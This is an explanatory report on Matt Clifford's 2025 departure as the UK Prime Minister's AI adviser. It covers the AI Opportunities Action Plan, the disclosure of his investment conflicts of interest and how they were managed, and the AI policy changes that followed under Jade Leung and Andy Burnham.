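# Matt Clifford's June 2025 departure as the UK Prime Minister's AI adviser

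## Clifford's government roles and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In June 2025 Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, announced that he would step down at the end of July as adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) to the UK Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. He wrote on LinkedIn that he needed to spend more time with a sick family member (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). His investments had been in the news earlier that year, after *Revealed*, published by the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms, mostly through the investment company he co-founded. No published evidence connects that reporting with his decision to leave.

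By then, Clifford had worked for Conservative and Labour governments for almost three years, often in more than one post at a time. The dates of the last four posts below come from *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy at the time.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | from 15 August 2022 |
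| Design of the Frontier AI Taskforce | spring 2023 |
| Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 |
| Member of the AI Safety Institute advisory board | from 3 November 2023 |
| Lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 |
| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | from 13 January 2025, for a term due to end on 12 January 2026 |

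### Entrepreneurs First

Clifford made his career at Entrepreneurs First (EF), which he founded with Alice Bentinck in 2011, aged 25, after working at the consultancy McKinsey. EF backs people who do not yet have a company, whereas most venture capital firms invest in existing ones. In the World Economic Forum's *Matt Clifford*, he says that EF selects and funds individuals and works with them for six months while they build a team and test an idea.

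EF makes money as other venture investors do, from shares in the companies it helps to create. Many start-ups fail, so the return depends on a few whose shares become worth far more than EF paid. In 2022 EF raised £130 million to invest, as UKTN reported in *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023). Clifford writes on his website that the companies built at EF are together worth more than $16 billion, and that EF's holding company raised capital in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. EF's backers include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022.

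Many, but not all, of EF's companies work on AI, so a policy that made British AI start-ups more valuable as a group would also make EF more valuable. Clifford moved from chief executive to chair of EF in 2023, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, but DSIT's register still listed him as chief executive in February 2025.

### From ARIA to Bletchley

In July 2022 the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, appointed Clifford as the first chair of ARIA, a new public agency for high-risk research inspired by the American defence research agency ARPA. The role was his first large public post and had little to do with AI policy. According to the UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, the chief executive, Ilan Gur, would set the agenda and direct the funding, and Clifford would oversee the agency's governance.

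Clifford turned to AI that same summer. According to *Matt Clifford*, an Observer profile (Clarke, 2025), Hoffman stayed behind after an EF board meeting and showed him a demonstration of ChatGPT, months before its release. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments. Hoffman had not, so Clifford used his contacts at ARIA to arrange a meeting between Rishi Sunak, who was about to become Prime Minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. After ChatGPT came out in November, ministers relied on Clifford to help them understand it.

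In spring 2023 Clifford helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team for AI safety research, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). On his own website, he writes that he led the design work. The investor Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, which started with £100 million of public money. It became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Clifford's case for the new body was that governments had protocols for dealing with one another but, he told TIME, none for dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

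Sunak then chose Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, to prepare an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* described Clifford as one of very few people from the private sector ever to hold such a diplomatic role, and said he would do it separately from his work at ARIA. He took a sabbatical from EF.

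A week after the summit, Clifford described its results to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley declaration, a shared statement on the risks of the most advanced AI, and agreed to produce a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine AI companies and a smaller group of like-minded governments had agreed that states would help to test new models for extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow, in South Korea and France. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and that the companies could in theory withdraw from the testing agreement the next day.

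At that hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute. "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders," he answered. He added that he would help the institute in whatever way it asked, as far as his responsibilities to those shareholders allowed. According to DSIT's dates, he had joined the institute's advisory board five days before the hearing, and he later became the board's vice-chair.

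### The Action Plan

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and within weeks the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Clifford to work out how AI could raise economic growth and improve public services. The UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits* set a September deadline and promised that the work would draw on people from industry and civil society. DSIT ended Clifford's term as lead reviewer on 3 September, but some footnotes in the published plan cite sources accessed in October and December, so work on it continued through the autumn.

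DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January 2025, contains 50 recommendations in three parts. The first part covers foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The second covers getting public services and private firms to use AI. In the third, Clifford argued that the UK needed "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI, and that the market would not produce them unaided. He wrote that the UK had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He had also used the words "maker" and "taker" with MPs in 2023, when he said the summit had left open the question of AI development being concentrated in a few companies.

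Five of his proposals, or groups of proposals, matter for what follows.

The AI Research Resource is a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and smaller companies. Clifford wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Academics, start-ups and hardware suppliers would gain most. The academics and start-ups could train models on machines they could not afford to buy.

Data centres in AI growth zones would get faster planning approval and quicker access to clean power. The zones would directly benefit data centre developers and the AI companies that rent space from them. Clifford also wanted them to help local economies in places such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland that already have spare energy capacity.

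The Action Plan recommended creating UK Sovereign AI, a unit with the power to "invest in, incubate and spin out AI companies" and to enter joint ventures. It could also offer firms computing power, public data and help in recruiting from abroad. In return, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over the technology. Founders and their existing investors stood to gain. This recommendation is the closest to EF's own business, because the unit's possible activities include "supporting entrepreneurs to create new companies".

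Under the plan, regulators would get money for AI expertise, run trial schemes for new products and publish a yearly account of how they had enabled innovation. Clifford suggested that if these measures proved too weak, ministers could consider a central body with statutory powers to license trials of AI products and override sector rules. This would benefit companies with products in heavily regulated fields, such as driverless vehicles and drones.

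Developers train AI models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. A text and data mining exception would let them do so without a licence, and under the UK proposal it would apply unless the copyright owner opted out. Clifford asked for rules "at least as competitive as the EU". The exception would reduce developers' costs and legal doubt, but writers, musicians and publishers could lose licence fees. Clifford pointed out that the European approach left them some control over the use of their work.

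AI companies do well out of this list, but Kyle had asked for a plan to grow the AI sector, and any serious answer would have helped the firms in it. Clifford also recommended measures to oversee those firms, including more money for AISI and quick clarity on how the state would regulate the most powerful models. The text is therefore poor evidence that he wrote it to suit his own holdings. Public information is enough, however, to establish that he was, through EF, among the people the plan would benefit.

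Starmer endorsed the plan the day it was published and promised to take its recommendations forward. Press reports described the government as accepting all 50, but in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), DSIT marked only 47 as "agree". It marked two as "partially agree", one on creating a licensable set of British media for training AI and the other on easing visas for graduates of top foreign universities. On text and data mining, DSIT wrote only that the government had launched a consultation.

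Some of the 47 recommendations came with specific commitments. The first growth zone would be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, if the government could find a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data centre there and later expand it to 500 megawatts. A new supercomputer would at least double the AI Research Resource. Kyle told MPs that the sovereign AI team would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce (*Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, UK Parliament, 2025). For many other recommendations, "agree" meant that DSIT would explore the idea or report back later in the year.

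### The adviser role

Also on 13 January, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) gave him four tasks, all meant to help carry out the Action Plan, whose recommendations he had written. He would advise on policies to grow the AI sector and spread the use of AI, on ways to attract talent and entrepreneurs to the UK, and on the country's sovereign AI capability. He would also act as an ambassador on AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies.

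The post was unpaid, and Clifford reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. He kept his positions at EF and ARIA. In reply to a parliamentary question about the type of appointment, the DSIT minister Feryal Clark said the government had "directly appointed" him (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025). In a direct ministerial appointment, a minister chooses someone without advertising the post or holding an open competition. This is quick and lets a government bring in a person it already trusts, but no panel compares the candidate with others or questions them about their outside interests before the minister decides.

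Clifford's role was formally advisory. Ministers made the decisions, and civil servants in DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit carried them out. His influence in practice is harder to establish from published documents, but few outside advisers have had the Prime Minister publicly endorse their entire programme on their first day.

### The argument over his influence

In late 2024, before the Action Plan was published and before he became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, the Financial Times reported concerns that Clifford, an unelected investor, was shaping too much of the country's AI policy. According to ITPro's summary of the report, one critic found it "puzzling" that the man who had run the safety summit was now more or less writing the government's AI strategy. Others objected to his interest in AI safety because they thought he worried about remote catastrophes at the expense of bias, inaccuracy,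 copyright and the economic benefits of AI.

That last objection is only partly fair. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that he considered bias a safety risk, and described a demonstration at Bletchley in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. But he acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

His defenders told the Financial Times that he was "warm and personable" and knew how to work with politicians, but his record was a stronger qualification. He saw the importance of ChatGPT before most of Whitehall had heard of it, he could get the heads of AI companies to meet ministers, and he had helped bring the United States and China to sign the same declaration. Few people in Britain could have offered a new government all of that in July 2024. But he had acquired much of this knowledge and most of these contacts as an investor, so a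 government that wanted his expertise also had to accept his financial interests.

In British public bodies, a *conflict of interest* exists when a private interest could influence a public duty, or when people could reasonably think so. DSIT's rules for appointees cover both cases, and neither requires proof that the person acted improperly. A *mitigation* is a condition meant to stop the private interest from affecting the public work. One common mitigation is *recusal*, staying out of a discussion or decision in which one has an interest. Another is *divestment*, selling or giving up the holding, as Clifford did with his shares in the AI company Faculty.

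Recusal works well when a decision concerns one company, such as a contract it has bid for, but much less well for something like copyright reform, which would affect every AI developer in the country. An adviser with interests across the industry who stayed out of all such questions would have had very little left to advise on.

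## How his investments were declared, restricted and criticised

DSIT had other ways to manage conflicts of interest besides recusal. Appointees first declared their outside interests privately to the department. The Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, then agreed mitigations with them, and DSIT published a register of interests on the government's website. DSIT published a far shorter list of Clifford's interests than it held privately, and most of the later argument about him concerns that gap.

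The department had at least become more open about its conditions. When Hogarth took charge of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, the Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, reviewed his direct and indirect holdings and began agreeing a measure for each. But she told a House of Lords committee that the signed statement was commercially sensitive and would stay private (Munby, 2023). The government's website lists all 15 of Clifford's conditions as the Prime Minister's adviser.

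### What Clifford agreed to

The trading rules applied to any company with a main or significant part of its business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills in the UK, or computing and digital infrastructure. These are the main conditions in the register from DSIT:

| Area | What Clifford agreed to | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Leave any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest | The appointment |
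| New investments | Make none in the fields above | The appointment |
| Existing holdings | Keep them the same size unless the Permanent Secretary consented in writing | The appointment |
| Procurement | Take no part in any public sector purchasing decision | The appointment |
| EF | Stay out of investment decisions, and give no investment advice to EF and no advice to its companies in these fields | Until ten weeks after the appointment |
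| Faculty | Use "reasonable endeavours" to sell his shares, at no more than their price when he signed | Six months, after which he and DSIT would decide what to do |

These terms were fairly strict for an unpaid post. Clifford, who co-founded the investment firm EF, could not take part in its investment decisions, and EF could not invest in any AI company that he had advised or coached since his appointment. Because he left at the end of July 2025, the ten-week restriction lasted until early October. The Permanent Secretary could release him earlier by confirming in writing that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about policy in the field concerned.

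The conditions restricted Clifford's activities far more than his holdings. He kept his share of EF, and EF could still invest in AI start-ups.

Faculty, a London AI consultancy, was the exception. The Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* put its government contracts at £26.6 million or more. It had also carried out tests for AISI since 2023. Clifford was vice-chair of AISI's advisory board, so he owned part of a supplier to the institute he was advising. Faculty was working on military drones with another start-up, Hadean, in which he also had an interest through a partnership called EF3 Holdings. DSIT did not require him to sell his interest in Hadean.

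Clifford had agreed to an earlier set of terms in 2024 as lead reviewer of the Action Plan, which DSIT released as Annex A to a freedom of information response. Under those terms, he still owned Faculty shares while he wrote the plan. The requirement to sell appears in the terms for his role as adviser, which began on the day the government published the plan.

### A trading freeze and a price cap

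The Faculty condition was stronger than the others, and a hypothetical example shows why. If an adviser owns 2% of an AI company worth £5 million, the stake is worth £100,000. If the government then changes a policy and investors value the company at £8 million as a result, the stake rises to £160,000.

An adviser who knew of the change in advance and was free to trade could have bought another 2% for £100,000 and made an extra £60,000. A trading freeze prevents this, and also stops the adviser from selling just before bad news. But the original 2% has still gained £60,000 on paper without any trade, and the adviser can take the profit once the freeze ends.

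Now suppose the adviser has agreed to sell at no more than the price on the day of signing. The sale brings in at most £100,000, even if it goes through after the policy change, so the adviser no longer has any reason to care whether the company benefits from the policy. The buyer gets the £60,000 instead, so it matters who the buyer is. The Faculty clause set no rule about who the buyer could be.

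The cap also does not cover gains made before signing. If Faculty became more valuable in late 2024 because investors expected a generous Action Plan, the clause on its own would have let Clifford keep the increase. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because DSIT treats the value of his shareholdings as personal data.

The cap was optional for Clifford's other AI holdings. If he asked to sell one, the Permanent Secretary could decide whether he should keep any rise in its value since the day before his appointment began. If he never asked, he was in the same position as the adviser with the frozen stake.

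### Recusal from a whole sector

The terms required Clifford to remove himself from "matters in which you have a financial interest", so how much they restricted him depends largely on what counts as a "matter". DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan terms of reference* covered how the UK could build an AI sector able to compete globally, as well as procurement policy and regulatory reform. A broad reading of "matter" would include nearly all of that work and of the adviser role that followed.

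DSIT more plausibly meant that he had to leave the room when a company he part-owned was under discussion, but could stay for policy affecting everyone in the industry. There is a reasonable case for this, since someone with shares in one AI company gains very little from a policy that helps hundreds of them.

Through EF, Clifford had an interest in hundreds of companies, so he had less reason than most shareholders to favour a particular firm and more reason to favour AI start-ups in general. Case-by-case recusal addresses only the risk of favouring a particular firm. Similarly, the procurement condition barred him from helping to choose a supplier, but his review had covered procurement policy.

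DSIT could have done more to manage Clifford's conflicts while keeping him as an adviser. It could have given copyright and the sovereign AI unit to someone else, or published a log of the discussions he left. The register states the recusal rule but does not record whether or when it was applied. His ARIA post raised the same problem in 2026, when Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether some conflicts were too significant for recusal (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

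### The disclosures and the replies

Clifford's declaration became public because a member of the public requested it in September 2024, along with Saul Klein's. Both men owned shares in Faculty and held positions linked to DSIT. In its *Response* (2024), dated 10 October, DSIT said it had published Clifford's declaration that day because of the wider public interest. By then he had been on the AISI advisory board for eleven months, and his formal term as lead reviewer had ended five weeks earlier.

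The requester had also asked how many potential conflicts officials had identified. DSIT replied that it held no total, and that the Permanent Secretary had instead agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations". It withheld the value of Clifford's holdings, so the register shows that he had invested in the German defence company Helsing but not what the stake was worth.

In January 2025, a week after Starmer launched the Action Plan, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund* revealed that two of Clifford's interests were missing from the register. One was his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, the investment arm of the advisory firm Hakluyt. He had joined the board in June 2024, a month before he began work on the plan. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund and reportedly still had an interest in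 it.

Democracy for Sale called the fund AI-focused and put its size at £40 million. Hakluyt's *Latest Annual Report* (2025) describes it more broadly, as a fund for high-growth companies that had passed its $50 million target in February 2024. The fund's portfolio included several AI businesses, and it had advertised that it could help companies with regulation and introduce them to decision-makers. This was an awkward association for a government's AI reviewer, even if he did none of that work himself.

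DSIT first told Democracy for Sale that Clifford had left Hakluyt Capital. The newsletter pointed out that he was still on the fund's website, and Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down the previous week, around the time the questions began. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company. He called it "obviously crucial" to manage conflicts carefully and said he believed DSIT's mitigations did so.

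ARIA's public *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) listed the role on 8 July 2024, two weeks before the Action Plan review began. ARIA listed it again on 10 October, the same day that DSIT, its sponsoring department, first published a register without it. By April 2025 ARIA had removed it.

The second omission was a stake in Accurx, which sells messaging and appointment-booking software to the NHS and had earned at least £27 million from it in four years. EF held about 12% of the company on behalf of Clifford and other investors, so his own share was smaller. He told Democracy for Sale that he had never been involved in any health policy related to Accurx's work.

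DSIT's February 2025 register lists Clifford's unpaid directorship of Accurx but not the stake, and the entry under "Procurements" is "None declared". That heading may cover only contracts with DSIT itself, but a reader unfamiliar with Accurx could not tell from the register that it is a large NHS supplier.

The parliamentary question that Clark answered about the type of appointment also asked what Clifford's financial interests were. Clark replied on 21 January that Clifford had declared them and agreed mitigations, and that "these are published on gov.uk" (Parallel Parliament). The published register still omitted EF's portfolio at that time.

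In January, DSIT told Democracy for Sale that the sale of interests was under way. On 24 February, six weeks after Clifford's appointment, the department recorded that he had sold all his Faculty shares, well within the six-month limit.

As the argument over copyright intensified that month, Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and independent member of the House of Lords, called the government's copyright consultation "fixed" in favour of AI companies. Her complaint did not depend on Clifford's shareholdings. But he had recommended copyright reform in the Action Plan, and EF had invested in companies that could benefit, so it was easy to link her complaint to the one about his investments.

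In March, Democracy for Sale reported that EF held stakes in 449 technology companies, many in health technology and life sciences. It had used a freedom of information request to get the list, which DSIT had declined to publish in January. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption called the earlier disclosure "extremely inadequate".

The list also pointed to the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for British start-ups that receives money from Google. According to Democracy for Sale, EF supported the coalition and had stakes in at least eight companies involved in it, and EF's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board. The coalition had lobbied for the copyright exception and had been meeting ministers about once a month to discuss copyright and AI regulation. A spokesperson replied that the group represents start-ups and that its talks with ministers "should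 come as no shock". DSIT and Clifford had not responded when the article appeared.

The coalition's reply is fair but incomplete. Such groups exist to lobby ministers, the coalition's website listed EF's support, and no published evidence shows Clifford directing any of its work. But ministers could hear the case for the exception from both their own adviser and an industry group, and mistake these for independent opinions even though EF had links to both.

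Published counts of his investments vary, mainly because they measure different things. Democracy for Sale counted 43 direct shareholdings in January. DSIT's February register lists 40, including EF itself and the Faculty stake he had just sold. It also lists four investments through EF3 Holdings and six private funds. The "almost 500" in the March headline adds EF's 449 stakes to his own. The Guardian referred only to more than 100 EF holdings. These counts don't measure how much Clifford stood to gain, which depends on the size of each stake and his share of EF.

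### What the critics got right

The headline of the January article accused Clifford of failing to declare his role at Hakluyt Capital, but the article does not support an accusation that he hid it from the government. Democracy for Sale wrote that it understood he had told DSIT about both the role and the interests he held through EF, and that the department had left them out of the register. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests "in full", and ARIA had been publishing the Hakluyt role for months. Nobody has published when he told DSIT about each interest, so some declarations may have been late, but there is no evidence that they were.

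The case against DSIT is much stronger. The code of conduct for board members of public bodies, as quoted by Democracy for Sale, requires them to declare relevant interests "publicly", and DSIT controlled the register in which Clifford's would appear. The newsletter understood that the department had withheld EF's investments as commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a real concern for a private investment firm, and the register did at least name EF. But DSIT released the list within two months of a formal request, which suggests that it was not very sensitive. Nor can commercial sensitivity explain why the register omitted an advisory role that was already on two other organisations' websites.

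Ian Blackford, a former leader of the Scottish National Party in Westminster, called the decision not to publish everything a "failure of government". He sat on the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, but he was giving his own opinion, and the committee had not ruled on the case.

Other critics thought Clifford's interests were too large to manage, however fully he declared them. An unnamed industry source told Democracy for Sale that the government should involve entrepreneurs, but should not have let one man with so many AI investments write the policy and then accepted it the same day. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, wanted ministers to consult a wider range of experts.

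This is a matter of judgement, and the conditions partly support both sides. They protected well against insider dealing and against Clifford steering a contract to a company he owned, but did very little to stop his financial interest in the sector from shaping his advice about it, or to stop people from reasonably suspecting that it would. Ministers chose to accept that risk when they appointed him. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), which postdates his time as adviser, makes the appointing minister accountable to Parliament for such a choice.

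Democracy for Sale cited no official finding that Clifford or DSIT had broken the rules, and none appears to have followed. This is some evidence in Clifford's favour, though a formal investigation that cleared him would be stronger evidence.

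## The June 2025 departure and UK AI policy afterwards

On 19 June 2025 Sky News reported that Clifford would leave the adviser role at the end of July, and he confirmed it on LinkedIn, citing a family reason. A government spokesperson told Sky News that he was leaving "for personal reasons" and that Starmer had thanked him for his work on the Action Plan, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025). Clifford would remain chair of EF and ARIA.

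Clifford wrote that his "tour of duty" was ending but he had five weeks left and was "extremely ambitious about what we can get done in that time", as quoted in UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* (2025). According to Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*, he also said that work on the plan would continue and that the recent spending review had set aside £2 billion for AI.

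### Why he left

The family explanation has the best support. Clifford gave it himself, to address speculation, according to *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down* (Hersey, 2025). The government's statement adds little, since officials would probably have used the same words for a less friendly parting. Clifford kept two posts as chair, which is consistent with the family explanation. Nugent quotes him as saying that he needed to "rebalance a bit", and giving up one of three posts is an ordinary way to do that.

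The phrase "tour of duty" fits some of the dates. Clifford began the Action Plan review on 22 July 2024, so he would have served a year by late July 2025. But DSIT had listed his term as adviser as ending on 12 January 2026. He may always have meant to serve one year, or he may have adopted the phrase after deciding to leave. Both are compatible with the family reason, because people who want to leave a job often wait for a natural break. June was also a convenient moment because the spending review had just funded his plan, though he did not say that this affected his decision.

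The remaining explanation is that Clifford left because of pressure over his investments. The main reports about them ran from January to March, and he announced his departure in June, but that timing alone cannot show that the reports caused it. If pressure had forced him out, one might expect signs such as a minister declining to defend him or an official briefing against him, but no published account describes any.

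Sky News reported that Clifford did not leave over a policy disagreement and that he might return to help the government later. Health Tech World, which relayed the report, names no source for this, and there could have been a disagreement about something other than policy. But a government that wanted distance from his shareholdings would have had little reason to consider having him back, or to leave him in charge of ARIA, where he had the same interests. He had also sold his Faculty shares by February.

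Clifford also resigned from ARIA in September 2026, after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic. That time, he publicly linked his resignation to the job, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). This does not prove why he left in June 2025, but nobody with direct knowledge has contradicted the reason he gave then.

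### Jade Leung's version of the job

The government had no successor ready when Clifford announced his departure, and some observers worried about the plan. Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, called him the "public face of UK AI globally" and claimed that his exit exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is" (The Stack, 2025). Baxter (2025), in *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role*, questioned whether a successor could sustain the momentum.

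The post stayed empty for about two weeks. On 15 August the government named Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of AISI, as Starmer's new AI adviser. According to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025), she had been governance lead at OpenAI until 2023. Like Clifford, she reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and she split her time between Number 10 and AISI.

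Jade Leung's title no longer contained the word "Opportunities". Clifford's job had been to get the Action Plan carried out, but the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), does not mention the plan. Her job was to help the UK gain from and "prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society.

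In practice the two jobs overlapped more than this suggests. When Leung left the post in 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI growth zones across the UK and securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. Ministers are generous in farewell tributes, so his praise is weak evidence of how much she did personally, but she evidently worked on parts of Clifford's programme.

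Leung's appointment also changed the conflict-of-interest question, because she came from a public institute, whereas Clifford had come from an investment firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. She did have a professional interest in AISI, whose budget and standing depended partly on the Prime Minister she advised. Senior officials often have such interests, and outsiders can see them much more easily than a portfolio of private shares.

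### What the government counted as done

A week before Clifford announced he was leaving, the spending review allocated £2 billion to the plan. According to The Stack, this would pay for the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, for AISI and for a technology education programme, with up to £500 million for the sovereign AI unit.

In January 2026 DSIT published a progress report and announced that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. Its account of four of the main areas shows how much work remained:

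| Area | In place by January 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI growth zones | Five designated zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland | The data centres, with a new delivery unit to arrange power and planning |
| Computing capacity | The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, running since July 2025 | A sixfold expansion at Cambridge by spring 2026, and the twentyfold national increase by 2030 |
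| Sovereign AI | Computing time for researchers and start-ups, and £8 million for a drug discovery dataset | The next phase from April 2026, backed by up to £500 million |
| Regulation | £12.5 million in two funds for regulators, and a call for evidence on a scheme for trying out AI products | Regulators' plans for enabling innovation, and their first annual reports on it |

DSIT was counting "commitments against" the 50 actions, so whether an action was "met" depended on what DSIT had promised in January 2025. Often it had promised only to explore an idea or report back, and an action could therefore count as met before what Clifford had asked for existed.

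DSIT credited the growth zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), published on the plan's first anniversary, reported that work to prepare the ground had begun at only one of the four zones announced by then. Developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection, particularly around London and the South East. Most of the £28.2 billion had presumably not yet been invested. DSIT itself listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks.

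Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, made a broader criticism in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026). Li argued that the government's online dashboard recorded inputs, such as money allocated and programmes launched, rather than faster economic growth, which was the result that mattered. In Li's view, British firms had enough trained people but were holding back because the rules were unclear, they did not know who would be liable if AI caused harm, and they had no good way to check that a system was safe.

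Li is right about what the count measures, but a year is too short for a plan like this to show up in national growth figures, and the essay has no data of its own on adoption. DSIT did report some actual use, saying that AI now assisted with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. That is better evidence than the million AI training courses it also reported, although it doesn't show whether patients did better.

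Private investment figures don't help in judging the plan either. City AM concluded that the plan had succeeded "measured purely in pounds invested", citing figures from the Startup Coalition, the lobby group that EF supported. Leading British AI firms had raised £20.2 billion, about 2% of it from the government. But this appears to be a running total, so some of the money may well have arrived before the plan existed.

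Hersey (2026), in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard*, found that even DSIT's own data showed the least progress on regulation. The department's nearest equivalent to the central body Clifford had suggested was the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme to supervise the use of products that existing regulation held back. A year on, it had reached the call for evidence.

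In January 2026, ministers were still saying they had made no final decision on whether to loosen copyright rules for AI training, City AM reported. DSIT's progress report does not discuss the text and data mining exception, but it describes the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where owners of digitised collections can license them. The exchange was being piloted with 12 cultural institutions. It resembles the licensable set of British media, one of the two recommendations that DSIT had only partially accepted. It gives AI developers a legal way to obtain some material, but does not settle whether they may train on other material without permission.

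### A new Prime Minister and the end of DSIT

The politicians behind Clifford's plan left their posts not long after he did. Kyle, who had commissioned it, became business secretary in autumn 2025, and Liz Kendall took over at DSIT. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister. Young (2026) reports in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that Kendall left the government that day. Burnham also sacked Kyle.

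Burnham then abolished DSIT. He moved responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

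The technology industry had objected as soon as reports of the closure appeared. The heads of techUK, an industry body, and of the Startup Coalition wrote to Burnham that the closure was "the wrong change at the wrong time", according to *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026). They liked having one department where researchers, companies and policymakers could meet. Clifford, no longer the prime minister's AI adviser, called the closure "a big mistake" on X, saying a reorganisation would take up the time of the most senior science and technology officials.

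Wilson (2026) argued in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* that the break-up had set British science policy back by several years and that prime ministers almost always overestimate the benefits of such changes. Wilson noted that Narayan would attend Cabinet, but as a minister of state without his own department.

Supporters of the change argued that AI affects every part of government, so the centre should run it. A Labour source also told the Financial Times that DSIT had "not been firing on all cylinders", and Atif Syed, the founder of the robotics company Wootzano, agreed that it needed a serious overhaul. Reorganisations cause delays, but DSIT could not order other departments to adopt AI, and much of the Action Plan depended on them doing so.

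Burnham's main new body was an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce. It would direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, became its chair and reported directly to the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Like the sovereign AI team, the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. In August the government chose a senior civil servant, Ollie Ilott, to lead the new taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

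Neither of the Cabinet Office's two July announcements mentions the Action Plan by name, but both repeat its main aims of economic growth and better public services. Narayan was also still praising the growth zones in September, so Burnham had not obviously abandoned the plan's contents. However, Starmer had measured progress against the plan's 50 recommendations, and a new Prime Minister had no particular reason to keep doing so.

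### How much depended on Clifford

The government's count of 38 actions is a poor test of Luciana's June 2025 warning and weak evidence that the plan did well without Clifford. It covers a year in which he was the adviser for more than six months, and DSIT gave no separate figure for the period after he left. Isambard-AI started up the month he left, so most of the work on it must have happened earlier.

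It is also hard to blame the delays on his absence. Even if he had served his full term, he could have done little about a ten-year wait for a grid connection. The copyright dispute had already stalled while he was in post, and his investments would have made him an awkward advocate for the exception.

His absence may have mattered more on regulation. Someone had to keep pressing dozens of regulators and the ministers responsible for them, and Clifford was well placed to do so because he had written the recommendations and could go directly to Starmer. He might have got the Growth Lab past its call for evidence sooner, but this is a guess, and he had already had six months in the job to try.

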